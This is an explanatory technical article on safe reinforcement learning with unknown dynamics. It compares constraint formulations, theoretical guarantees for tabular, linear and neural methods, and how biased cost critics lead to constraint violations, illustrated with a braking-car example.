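# Safe reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics: neural value functions, learned models and constraint guarantees

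## Keeping constraints in an environment that has to be learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect along the way. For example, a robot arm must not strike the person beside it, and a drone must stay clear of trees. Control engineers have kept machines within such limits for decades by using the equations of motion to predict how the machines will move, but this is much harder when the full equations are unknown. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that carries a load without knowing how the load's weight is distributed. Such an agent must learn from experience what its actions do, and must rely on what it has learned so far to stay within the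 limits.

### A car, a wall and the brakes

A car driving towards a wall must stop before reaching it. The *state* is the information that describes the situation at one moment, here the car's speed and its distance to the wall. An *action* is what the agent chooses at each step, such as how hard to press the brake. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Brake fully from 20 m onwards" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns speed and distance into pedal pressure. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, such as one point for every metre of progress.

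Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted total of all rewards from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. This expectation is an average over all randomness in the dynamics and the policy, and the averaging causes many problems.

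A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 10 m/s, that is 10 m if the brakes manage 5 m/s², and 20 m if they manage only 2.5 m/s². If the car is 15 m from a wall at that speed, the strong brakes can stop it with 5 m to spare, but with the weak ones it hits the wall at 5 m/s even if the agent brakes fully from that moment on. Whether the same distance and speed are safe or make a collision unavoidable therefore depends on the braking rate, which the agent does not know.

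*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) formally defines the doomed states as those that are not violations themselves but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, call them dead ends and also use the example of a braking car. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call them irrecoverable states. Their example is a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which could stop in time only by braking at about 25 times the acceleration of gravity. In a *viable* state, by contrast, some policy can still avoid failure.

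An engineer can specify the violations in advance, since defining a collision as "distance zero" requires no knowledge of the brakes. The irrecoverable states, from which a violation can no longer be avoided, depend on both the violations and the dynamics. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) illustrates this with a fast car on a slippery surface. An agent that does not know the dynamics therefore does not know which states are irrecoverable.

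### Costs and the constrained decision problem

The obvious way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty from the reward, and this can work. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop too low. Once they had found the right weight for the penalty, it did about as well as their constrained method. But the right weight varied a lot from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand.

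The usual alternative keeps safety in a separate account. At each step the agent incurs a *cost*, a number charged for unsafe behaviour, alongside its reward. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t. A policy then has two scores:

J_R(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

J_C(π) = E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]

where E stands for the expected value. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is the problem

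maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the *cost limit*. Some authors give cost its own discount factor, or several costs with a limit each, which changes little.

The *cost value function* V_C(s) is the expected discounted total of future cost from state s, just as V(s) is for reward. If a run ends at the first crash, a crash has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, then V_C(s) is the probability of crashing from s, as Zhang and colleagues point out. For the car at 15 m under full braking, this probability is 0 with strong brakes and 1 with weak ones. An agent that knew V_C exactly would know a great deal about danger without calculating a stopping distance. In practice, the agent learns an estimate of V_C from experience, called a *cost critic*.

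### Three kinds of constraint

The CMDP formula limits an *expected total cost*, which suits quantities that add up and do little harm in small amounts. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run contains any failure, however brief. With a limit δ of 0.01, at most one run in a hundred may contain a failure. A *state-wise constraint* is stricter and must hold at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that many real requirements have this form. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface, and being careful at other times does not make up for dropping it once.

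A policy can satisfy a limit on expected total cost and still fail badly in some runs. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a forbidden zone, a run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25. A policy that avoids the zone in 99 runs and spends the whole of the hundredth inside it has an average cost of 10, well within the limit. In general, a policy that incurs a cost of L in a fraction p of its runs and none otherwise satisfies the constraint whenever p × L is within the limit. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) states this for failures in 5% of runs.

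Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this in policies trained with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with exactly that run length and limit. They ran each policy 100 times and averaged the cost of its ten worst runs. These averages ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, so they are poor evidence that an acceptable average can hide bad runs. The clearest example is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the five algorithms, on the easiest task. Its mean cost was 19, within the limit, but its ten worst runs averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25, so it was hardly doing the task.

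The first two kinds of constraint are more closely related than the example suggests. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to connect them. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore ensures that at most 1% of runs fail, while a limit of 25 gives no useful bound on the failure probability. The tight limit also rejects some acceptable policies. A policy that enters the forbidden zone in only one run out of a thousand, but spends 50 steps there, has an expected count of 0.05 and exceeds the limit, even though its failure probability is only 0.1%.

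Mestres and colleagues prove a version of the same link and stress that it holds in only one direction. Their theory covers the chance constraint directly, but their experiments used the expected-cost substitute because learning tended to stall when the only safety signal was whether the whole run had avoided violations.

### During training and after it

*Training-time safety* means respecting the constraint during learning as well as afterwards. A policy that brakes in time once trained may have hit the wall hundreds of times during training. Those crashes hardly matter in a simulator, but on a real road, each crash that teaches the policy how weak the brakes are also wrecks a car. Zhang and colleagues note that methods which learn safety by trial and error will inevitably violate the constraint before they settle on a safe policy.

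The stronger guarantee, safety during training, is rare for expected-cost constraints. Wachi and colleagues compare methods by what their proofs cover. Among those that handle expected total cost while acting in the environment, they list only DOPE as safe during training and record no safety guarantee for most of the others. Methods for constraints that must hold at every step do much better in the same comparison, partly because they assume more. These classifications are also not settled. Wachi and colleagues classify RL-CBF, a 2019 method that corrects the agent's actions using a partly known dynamics model, as safe during training, while Zhao and colleagues classify it as safe after convergence.

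Keeping an agent safe during training is somewhat circular, because the agent has to brake to learn how strong the brakes are. If it first tries them with 15 m left, it risks not stopping in time. With 100 m left, the test is safe if the brakes can manage at least 0.5 m/s², but somebody has to know that beforehand. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem, which is why prior knowledge matters so much in what follows.

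### What "guarantee" can mean

Papers in this field use the word for at least five different things.

- For certain: no run ever breaks the constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this for any learning algorithm, during training and after it, if every run starts in the safe set and a perfect safety filter checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. Most of the difficulty has moved into the word "perfect".
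- With high probability: the constraint holds unless the data were unusually misleading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for every training episode.
- In expectation: the constraint holds on average. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) aims to meet a limit at each step in this sense, so in any single run the cost at that step can still exceed it.
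- In the limit: the constraint holds once learning has converged. Such a result need not cover the policy that the agent has after any particular number of runs.
- Measured only: the policy kept the constraint in tests, and no theorem applies.

The second meaning is easy to confuse with a chance constraint, since both involve a probability. A chance constraint limits how often the policy fails, while "with high probability" describes how often the proof's conclusion is wrong. A single guarantee can include both, such as "with 95% probability, the trained car hits the wall in at most 1% of its runs."

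Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays within a certain margin of the constraint throughout training. The margin depends on the errors in the agent's estimates. Confidence drops with every policy update, so being 95% sure over 1,000 updates requires a failure chance of only 0.00005 at each. The number of trial runs required before each update grows as that chance shrinks and as the number of policy parameters increases. The paper acknowledges that its experiments, which ended with a humanoid robot and a small drone running on real hardware, did not meet that requirement. The evidence for those two machines' safety therefore comes from measurements, not from the theorem.

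Testing a policy is useful, but it can miss rare failures. A policy that fails in 1% of its runs has about a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure.

### Learning with and without a dynamics model

The agent in the car can learn in two ways. A *model-free* method learns a policy or value function directly from experience. When the car brakes 15 m from the wall, hits it and incurs the cost, the agent raises its estimate of V_C for that state. After more runs, it also raises the estimates for the states that lead there. Given enough crashes, the estimates place the boundary between safe and unsafe states at about 20 m for a car with weak brakes doing 10 m/s. The method uses neither the braking rate a nor the formula for stopping distance, so it works just as well for brakes that fade or grab. But it finds the boundary largely by crashing. If only crashes incur a cost, stopping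 10 cm from the wall and stopping 100 m from it both have zero cost, so the agent learns little from the near miss.

A *model-based* method first learns a *dynamics model*, an approximation of the dynamics used for prediction or simulation. For the car, the model can be a single number, the braking deceleration a. If 0.2 seconds of full braking slow the car from 10 to 9 m/s, a is 5 m/s²; if they slow it only to 9.5 m/s, a is 2.5 m/s². The agent can run this test far from the wall and calculate the stopping distance for every speed without crashing. Brunke and colleagues describe the general pattern as splitting the dynamics into a part known beforehand, here the relation between speed, time and distance, and an uncertain part that must be learned from data.

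The weakness of relying on a model is that the model can be wrong. If the agent estimates a at 3.5 m/s² when the true value is 3, it predicts a stopping distance of 14.3 m and treats 15 m as enough room to brake, but it needs 16.7 m. Sue and colleagues raise this objection to Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, which plans with a learned model, because wrong predictions can lead the agent to mistake unsafe states for safe ones. However, an engineer can reason about an error in a. If tests show that a lies between 3 and 4, a cautious agent can plan for 3.

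Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, find that research on these functions, which control theorists use to prove stability and safety, has moved decisively towards model-free methods since 2017, although they agree that having a model seems naturally to give stronger guarantees. Part of the reason must be that few machines are as simple as this car. Sue and colleagues tested their model-free method on a soft robotic limb, which bends along its whole length and has no convenient formula like v²/(2a). Model-free methods also become more complicated in such cases. With only distance and speed to consider, the agent could keep its estimates of V_C in a table, but no table is large enough when the state is a camera image or the posture of a humanoid robot, so a neural network has to take its place.

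## Why methods without a dynamics model use neural value functions

An unsafe action often has zero cost at the moment the agent takes it. Suppose the car with weak brakes is doing 10 m/s, is 21 m from the wall, and needs 20 m to stop. If the agent coasts for another 0.2 seconds, the car is 19 m away and can no longer stop in time, but the cost is still zero. Even if the agent brakes fully from then on, the car hits the wall 3.1 seconds later at a little over 2 m/s. An agent that acts ten times a second therefore makes the mistake about 30 steps before it incurs the cost.

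An agent with a dynamics model can discover this in advance by simulating full braking from 19 m step by step and checking whether the distance reaches zero. An agent without a model can use only what it stored from earlier runs, so it has to store some estimate of future cost.

The cost value function V_C is not quite enough for this purpose. To choose between braking and coasting, the agent has to compare the future cost of the two actions, and V_C gives a number for each state only. With a model, it could work out which state each action leads to and look up V_C there. Without one, it stores the *action-value function* Q_C(s, a), the expected discounted total cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. This function satisfies the *Bellman equation*

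Q_C(s, a) = E[c + γ Q_C(s′, a′)]

where c is the immediate cost, s′ the next state and a′ the action the policy chooses there. Calculating the expectation would require the dynamics, but the environment supplies a sample of s′ every time the agent acts. The agent then moves its stored Q_C(s, a) a little towards c + γ Q_C(s′, a′). Because this target contains another estimate, the procedure is called *bootstrapping*. Over many runs it carries the cost of a crash back from the wall to the moment when the agent should have braked.

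### Why a table fails

A table is practical for the car. With 100 cells for distance, 30 for speed and 5 for brake pressure, it has 15,000 entries. A typical simulated walking robot has 17 numbers in its state, mostly joint angles and velocities, and 6 in its action, one for each motor. At ten cells per dimension, the table has 10^23 entries, and an agent that updated a million of them every second would need about three billion years to update each one once. With only two cells per dimension, the table shrinks to 8.4 million entries and fits in memory, but it distinguishes only which half of its range each joint is in, which is hardly enough to keep a robot upright.

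Even with unlimited memory, an agent using a table would need a lot of data. The table stores a separate estimate for each cell, so a crash from 14.5 m doesn't change the estimate for 15.5 m. The agent would have to enter every dangerous cell to learn that it is dangerous, and enter it repeatedly if the dynamics are random.

*Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, 2019) treats this as necessary when the number of states is enormous. For the walker, a neural network with 23 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has 72,193 parameters. Many states share each parameter, so a crash from 14.5 m also raises the estimate at 15.5 m and at distances the car has never visited. This generalisation makes learning possible in large problems, but the estimates for unvisited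 states are extrapolations and may be too high or too low.

### What the Bellman update loses

When values are stored in a table, repeated Bellman updates shrink their errors. Suppose the agent updates every entry using the exact expectation for a fixed policy. The immediate cost c is correct, so any error in the target comes from the next state's estimate, multiplied by γ. An average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, a thousand sweeps reduce it to less than 0.005% of its original size. Learning from random samples is slower, but it still converges if the agent keeps visiting every entry and gradually reduces the size of its corrections.

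A network cannot set its estimates one at a time. Each round of training adjusts the parameters to fit all the targets reasonably well, and this fitting step can add more error than the factor γ removes. This can happen even in a formula with a single parameter w. Suppose the estimated cost is w in state A and 2w in state B. A always leads to B, B ends the run, and nothing ever incurs a cost, so the correct value is w = 0. If w starts at 0.1, γ is 0.99, and training uses only visits to A, the first target for A is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, so w becomes 0.198. That raises the estimate for B to 0.396 and the next target for A to 0.392. The estimates nearly double each round without limit, even though the formula can represent the correct answer.

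If the data contain A and B equally often, the best fit multiplies w by about 0.4 in each round and the estimates shrink to zero. Convergence therefore depends on where the data come from. An agent that learns only from its current policy would see B every time it saw A, but many methods reuse old runs to reduce the new data they need, and those runs may cover the states in quite different proportions. Programmers make deep networks more stable with techniques such as computing the targets from an older copy of the network. These help a great deal, but no general theorem guarantees that the network converges to the true Q_C.

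### What theory guarantees for tables

Algorithms that keep a table have much stronger guarantees. One is *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), the method that Wachi and colleagues list as safe during training. It is a model-based method that counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. DOPE adds a safety margin to every estimated cost, and the margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits. It then chooses a policy whose cost, including the margin, is within the limit. To keep this caution from preventing exploration altogether, it uses optimistic reward estimates and assumes the most favourable of the plausible dynamics.

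At first the margins are so wide that no policy may qualify. DOPE therefore needs a baseline policy that somebody already knows to be safe, and runs it until the margins have narrowed. Under these assumptions, Bura and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. They also bound the *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

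S H³ √(A K) / m

for S states, A actions and K runs of H steps each, where m is the margin by which the baseline policy stays below the limit. Since the total grows only as √K, the average loss per run falls towards zero.

The test problems for DOPE were small. One had three states and two actions, and another was a video player whose state is the number of packets in a buffer that holds at most 20. DOPE never exceeded the limit in either, while an algorithm without the padded costs exceeded it substantially. The walker is a much larger problem. With ten cells per dimension, it has S = 10^17 states and A = 10^6 actions. Under the theorem, the initial period with the baseline policy lasts on the order of S²AH⁴/m² runs, which is at least 10^46 for runs of H = 1,000 steps.

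DOPE learns a model, but some tabular methods have theoretical guarantees without one. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduced Triple-Q, which stores one action-value table for reward, another for safety, and a running overestimate of the violation so far. Over K runs, its total violation is zero if K is large enough, but its regret grows as K^(4/5), compared with √K for DOPE. For a million runs, K^(4/5) is about 63,000 and √K is 1,000, so learning without a model seemed to increase regret considerably.

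### What theory guarantees for linear features

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, removed that gap and the dependence on the number of states together. They assume that somebody supplies a *feature map* φ(s, a), a list of d numbers describing each state and action, such that the dynamics and the costs are linear in it:

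P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

c(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Here P is the probability of reaching s′, and the agent knows neither μ nor θ. Substituting both into the Bellman equation gives

Q_C(s, a) = φ(s, a) · [θ + γ Σ μ(s′) V_C(s′)]

with the sum running over all next states. The bracket does not depend on s or a. So for every policy, Q_C is exactly a weighted sum of the d features, and a Bellman update never produces anything that such a sum cannot represent. The runaway example breaks this assumption. B's feature there is twice A's, so the probabilities of all the states B can lead to would have to add up to 2.

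Jin had already used this structure for problems without constraints. Ghosh and colleagues add a weight on the safety term that rises when the estimated cost is over the limit. Under the usual rule of taking the action with the best estimate, a tiny change in this weight can switch the chosen action and make the policy's cost jump. Their agent therefore chooses at random, with better actions more likely, so that the cost changes smoothly. Both regret and total violation grow as √K, and neither depends on the number of states.

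Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, had proved similar bounds under the related assumption that the dynamics are a weighted combination of known functions. For the car, these functions could be a dry-road model and a wet-road model, with only the proportions unknown. An agent given these functions already has much of a dynamics model, and Ghosh and colleagues do not count this method as model-free.

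In both of these results, "total violation" allows cautious runs to offset dangerous ones. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give an example in which the agent alternates between 1 above the limit and 1 below it. After 100 runs its total violation is zero, although it broke the constraint in half of them. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, handles constraints that apply at every step and counts every excess in full. The excess still grows only as √K, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate without prior knowledge of safe actions. LSVI-AE gives up safety during training because, early on, it tries actions that look unsafe so that it can avoid them later.

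*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves the same guarantee for linear features as DOPE's, that with high probability no run violates the constraint. Like DOPE, the paper's algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, needs a known safe policy, which it uses whenever it cannot find another that satisfies a pessimistic estimate of the constraint. Earlier work on linear features either allowed violations or required computing time that grew exponentially with the length of a run.

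| Algorithm | Dynamics | Known safe policy? | Regret after K runs | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | table | yes | S H³ √(AK) / m | none in any run |
| Triple-Q (Wei and colleagues) | table | no | H⁴ √(SA) K^(4/5) / m | total is zero for large K |
| OPDOP (Ding and colleagues) | mixture of known functions | no | d H³ √K | total grows as d H³ √K |
| Ghosh and colleagues | linear in known features | no | √(d³H⁴K) | total grows as √(d³H⁴K) |
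| LSVI-AE (Wei and colleagues) | linear in known features | no | √(d³H⁴K) | sum of all excesses grows as H √(dK) |
| OPSE-LCMDP (Kitamura and colleagues) | linear in known features | yes | √(d⁵H⁸K) / m | none in any run |

The table omits constants and logarithms. For Triple-Q, m is the margin that some unknown policy achieves. The LSVI-AE row applies when the cost function is linear.

These bounds are much smaller than the tabular ones, but they are still too large to be practical. Kitamura and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs its safe policy in at most about d³H⁴/m² runs. With d = 100 features and H = 1,000 steps per run, that limit is at least 10^12 runs, compared with 10^46 for the tabular walker. The true number may be much smaller, since this is only an upper limit. The proofs are also easy to get wrong. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*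 (2025) had to correct an error in earlier work on constrained learning, in a step that measures how varied the algorithm's value functions can be.

The linear assumption is a bigger obstacle. It requires the distribution of the next state to be a combination of the same d building blocks for every state and action. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can reach 1,000 different next states, this takes at least 1,000 building blocks, because each distribution puts all its probability on a different state. The number of features then grows with the number of states, as the size of a table does. Randomness can make the distributions overlap, which may allow a good approximation with fewer features, but the designer still has to choose φ before learning starts. For a walking robot, choosing it well would require knowing a lot about how the robot moves.

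### Extensions to richer functions

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn the features too. The agent chooses them from a finite collection of candidates, one of which must be exactly right. The returned policies have regret and total violation of order √K. However, the agent must also try random actions to learn the features, and a robot can collide during those trials even if the returned policy is safe. Counting these trials raises both bounds to order K^(3/4). The paper states that its results do not imply safety in each run during learning. The agent finds its features by fitting the probabilities of next states, so it has in effect learned a dynamics model.

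*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) develops guarantees for the last policy produced by training, which is the one an engineer would install. Many theorems cover only the average of all policies from training, and that average can satisfy the limit even when the last policy violates it. The paper's method does not build a model, and its guarantees apply to large problems with suitable structure.

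*Offline* methods learn from a fixed set of data and never act during learning. For these, *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives a bound that allows quite general function classes. With n data points, the possible shortfall on the constraint is proportional to

√(log(number of candidate functions) / n)

In theory, the logarithm keeps the bound manageable even for very large function classes. A network with 72,193 parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^2,310,176 different functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1.6 million, so the square root falls to 0.01 at 16 billion data points. With γ = 0.99, the theorem multiplies the square root by roughly 100 or more, so useful guarantees would need far more data. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves its optimisation problem exactly, which nobody can ensure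 for a deep network.

Other theorems deal with neural critics directly. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar, 2026) proves that the average constraint violation over T steps falls as 1/√T, apart from the approximation errors of the policy and the critic. The proof uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a way of analysing very wide networks. Training changes each parameter of such a network so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. Much of the linear theory therefore applies, with features set by the network's random starting parameters.

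The leftover errors matter because more training steps do not remove them. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) separates these errors for unconstrained problems where the agent cannot see the whole state. One comes from the gap between the real network and its linear version. Another comes from the network's limited ability to represent the true value function, and it shrinks as the network becomes wider and deeper. Only the error from unfinished critic training disappears with more updates. An engineer cannot use these bounds to determine whether a particular walker's cost critic is accurate to within 0.01.

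Some of the conditions are demanding even without a neural network. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same 1/√T rate for general policies if the learner knows the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the system's state barely depends on where it started. Without that knowledge, the rate is slightly slower, at 1/T^0.4, and T must be at least on the order of the mixing time to the power of 20, which is about 10^20 steps for a mixing time of 10 steps.

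### Does it have to be a neural network?

One serious alternative to a neural value function is *model predictive control* (MPC), a method from control engineering. MPC uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) uses such a planner in place of a deep network. It estimates Q(s, a) as the lowest total cost the planner can achieve if its first action is a. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner's parameters, including those in its costs and its model of the dynamics.

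Zanon and Gros cite an earlier proof that a planner with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce the optimal value functions exactly even with a wrong model, because changes to its cost functions can compensate for prediction errors. However, their planner keeps to the constraint only for disturbances within a certain set, so safety is guaranteed only if that set contains every disturbance that can really happen. They point out that no finite amount of data can ensure this without further assumptions. If a hundred tests put the braking rate between 3 and 4 m/s², the next one could still give 2.5. To keep the calculations manageable, they also use a linear model and treat all other behaviour as disturbance, which makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

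Kushwaha and Biron regard the structure of such planners as an advantage over deep networks, which are hard to explain and come with few guarantees. Zanon and Gros also describe safety guarantees with deep networks as an open problem. But their method avoids the network by using a dynamics model, which may be rough, so an agent without a model can't use it.

*Kernel methods* need neither a network nor hand-picked features. They estimate the value at a new point from the values at similar points in the data, using a kernel, a formula that defines similarity. Gaussian processes, which are used later to learn dynamics models, are kernel methods. Wei and colleagues allow the cost function in LSVI-AE to have this form, although the dynamics must still be linear in known features. Exact kernel methods are impractical for large datasets because they compare every data point with every other, so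 a million steps of experience produce a matrix with 10^12 entries. In 23 dimensions, most new points also have no close neighbours in the data unless the kernel reflects some knowledge of the problem.

The agent can also check whether a policy satisfies J_C(π) ≤ d without a value function, by running the policy many times and averaging the total costs. This involves no bootstrapping, so errors do not build up from one estimate to the next, and the accuracy does not depend on the size of the state. If a policy crashes in 1% of its runs, 10,000 runs measure that rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The method works very well for checking a finished policy but is much less useful for choosing actions, because the average for the whole policy does not show that coasting is fatal at 21 m and harmless at 60 m. Every change to the policy also requires new runs, some of which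 may end in a crash.

Methods with a dynamics model still need value functions. A planner that predicts only 2 seconds ahead from 19 m misses the collision, since the car hits the wall after 3.1 seconds. Zanon and Gros add a cost and a constraint at the end of the planning horizon to account for everything that happens later. Engineers can calculate a suitable cost and constraint for a linear system, but for a humanoid robot the final cost is often a neural value function, which has the same weaknesses as any other.

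An agent without a model needs some estimate of the long-term cost of individual actions, and in a large problem that estimate must extend to states the agent has never visited. The estimate doesn't have to come from a neural network, but networks are the usual choice because they can do this without hand-made features or a known form for the dynamics, which the theorems for linear features and for MPC rely on. A good model makes the agent less dependent on the network, because the agent can simulate the near future and needs the learned estimate only for what comes after. For the car, simulating 4 seconds of braking is enough to make the learned estimate unnecessary.

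## How errors in estimated cost become constraint violations

A cost critic whose errors average out to zero can still lead an agent to break its constraint. Because the agent uses the critic's estimates to choose its actions, it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Bootstrapping then passes these underestimates back to earlier states, and the agent collects little of the data from dangerous states that could correct them.

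### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose two actions have the same true future cost, and the estimate for each is wrong by either +2 or −2, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each estimate is correct on average. But if the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is too high only when both errors are +2, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 2 too low. The expected error of the lower estimate is

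¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1

so on average the agent expects 1 less cost than it will incur.

Researchers first studied the mirror image of this effect, for rewards. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, builds its targets from whichever next action has the highest estimated value, so it tends to overestimate reward. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a 1993 formula by Thrun and Schwartz for m actions of equal value whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε. Each target is then too high by up to

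γ ε (m − 1) / (m + 1)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 2, the bias is 0.6 for two actions and about 1.5 for ten. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also prove that errors can cause this bias without being random. If the errors of m equally good actions sum to zero and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For costs the signs are reversed, so the lowest estimate is too low by at least the same amount. Random dynamics, too little data and an unsuitable network architecture can therefore all cause the bias.

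The same paper tested for the effect in a deep network trained on Atari video games. The network's estimates ended up consistently higher than the rewards its policy actually collected, and in the two most extreme games the scores dropped when the overestimation began. The remedy, *double Q-learning*, chooses the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If the second set's errors are independent of the first's, the expected error in the two-action example is zero.

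An agent with a cost limit does not always minimise cost. A *Lagrangian* method, for example, maximises reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts the weight λ during learning. While λ is zero, errors in the cost estimates do not affect what the agent does. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the policy starts to minimise estimated cost once λ is above zero. The bias therefore sets in when the agent starts to account for the constraint.

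### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Now suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step whatever it does, and γ is 0.9. The true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the critic starts at exactly 10, and fresh errors of ±2 affect the two next actions at every update, the average target is

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 9.1

The next estimate is 1 + 0.9 × (9.1 − 1) = 8.29. The estimate keeps falling until it satisfies Q = 1 + 0.9 × (Q − 1), which gives Q = 1. It then includes the immediate cost and none of the future cost. In general, an average error of b at each choice lowers the estimate by γb/(1 − γ), which is 9b when γ is 0.9 and 99b when γ is 0.99. This example is pessimistic because it assumes errors of the same size in every update. If the agent stored its estimates in a table, it could average the errors away over many samples.

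The error also spreads from one state to another. Suppose the critic underestimates the cost at 19 m from the wall, where the car with weak brakes can no longer stop. That estimate becomes part of the target for coasting at 21 m, where the car can still stop, so the critic also learns to underestimate the cost of coasting at the last moment when braking would help.

Besides spreading a bias, bootstrapping can make an algorithm unstable when combined with function approximation and *off-policy* data, meaning data that some other policy collected. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this combination as the "deadly triad". The earlier one-parameter example, in which the estimates nearly doubled in each round, has all three components. The standard update does converge with linear features and data from the current policy.

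Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured how often this happens with deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They tried 336 settings of a deep Q-learning program on each of 57 Atari games, three times each. They kept rewards between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, the estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. Many rose quickly to over a million, but most of these later fell back below 100, and none grew without limit. Computing the targets from an older copy of the network made impossible values much rarer. Larger networks produced them more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

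*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) has since provided some of the missing theory. For networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, it bounds the destabilising effects of off-policy data and of the network's nonlinearity. A regularisation term, which penalises large parameters, offsets what remains. Runaway estimates are therefore less of a worry now, but a stable critic can still be biased. This bias is harder for a programmer to spot, because an estimate of 1 where the true value is 10 looks plausible, unlike an estimate of a million where the maximum is 100.

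### Few data where the danger is

Programmers usually train a critic to minimise its average squared error,

average of (Q_C(s, a) − target)²

over the steps in its data. Suppose one step in 10,000 comes from a state where a crash is certain, so the correct value is 1, and the correct value everywhere else is 0. A critic that outputs 0 for every state has a mean squared error of only 0.0001, yet it is completely wrong about the only states that matter. Training usually works through random batches of data, and about 39 out of 40 batches of 256 steps would contain no dangerous state at all.

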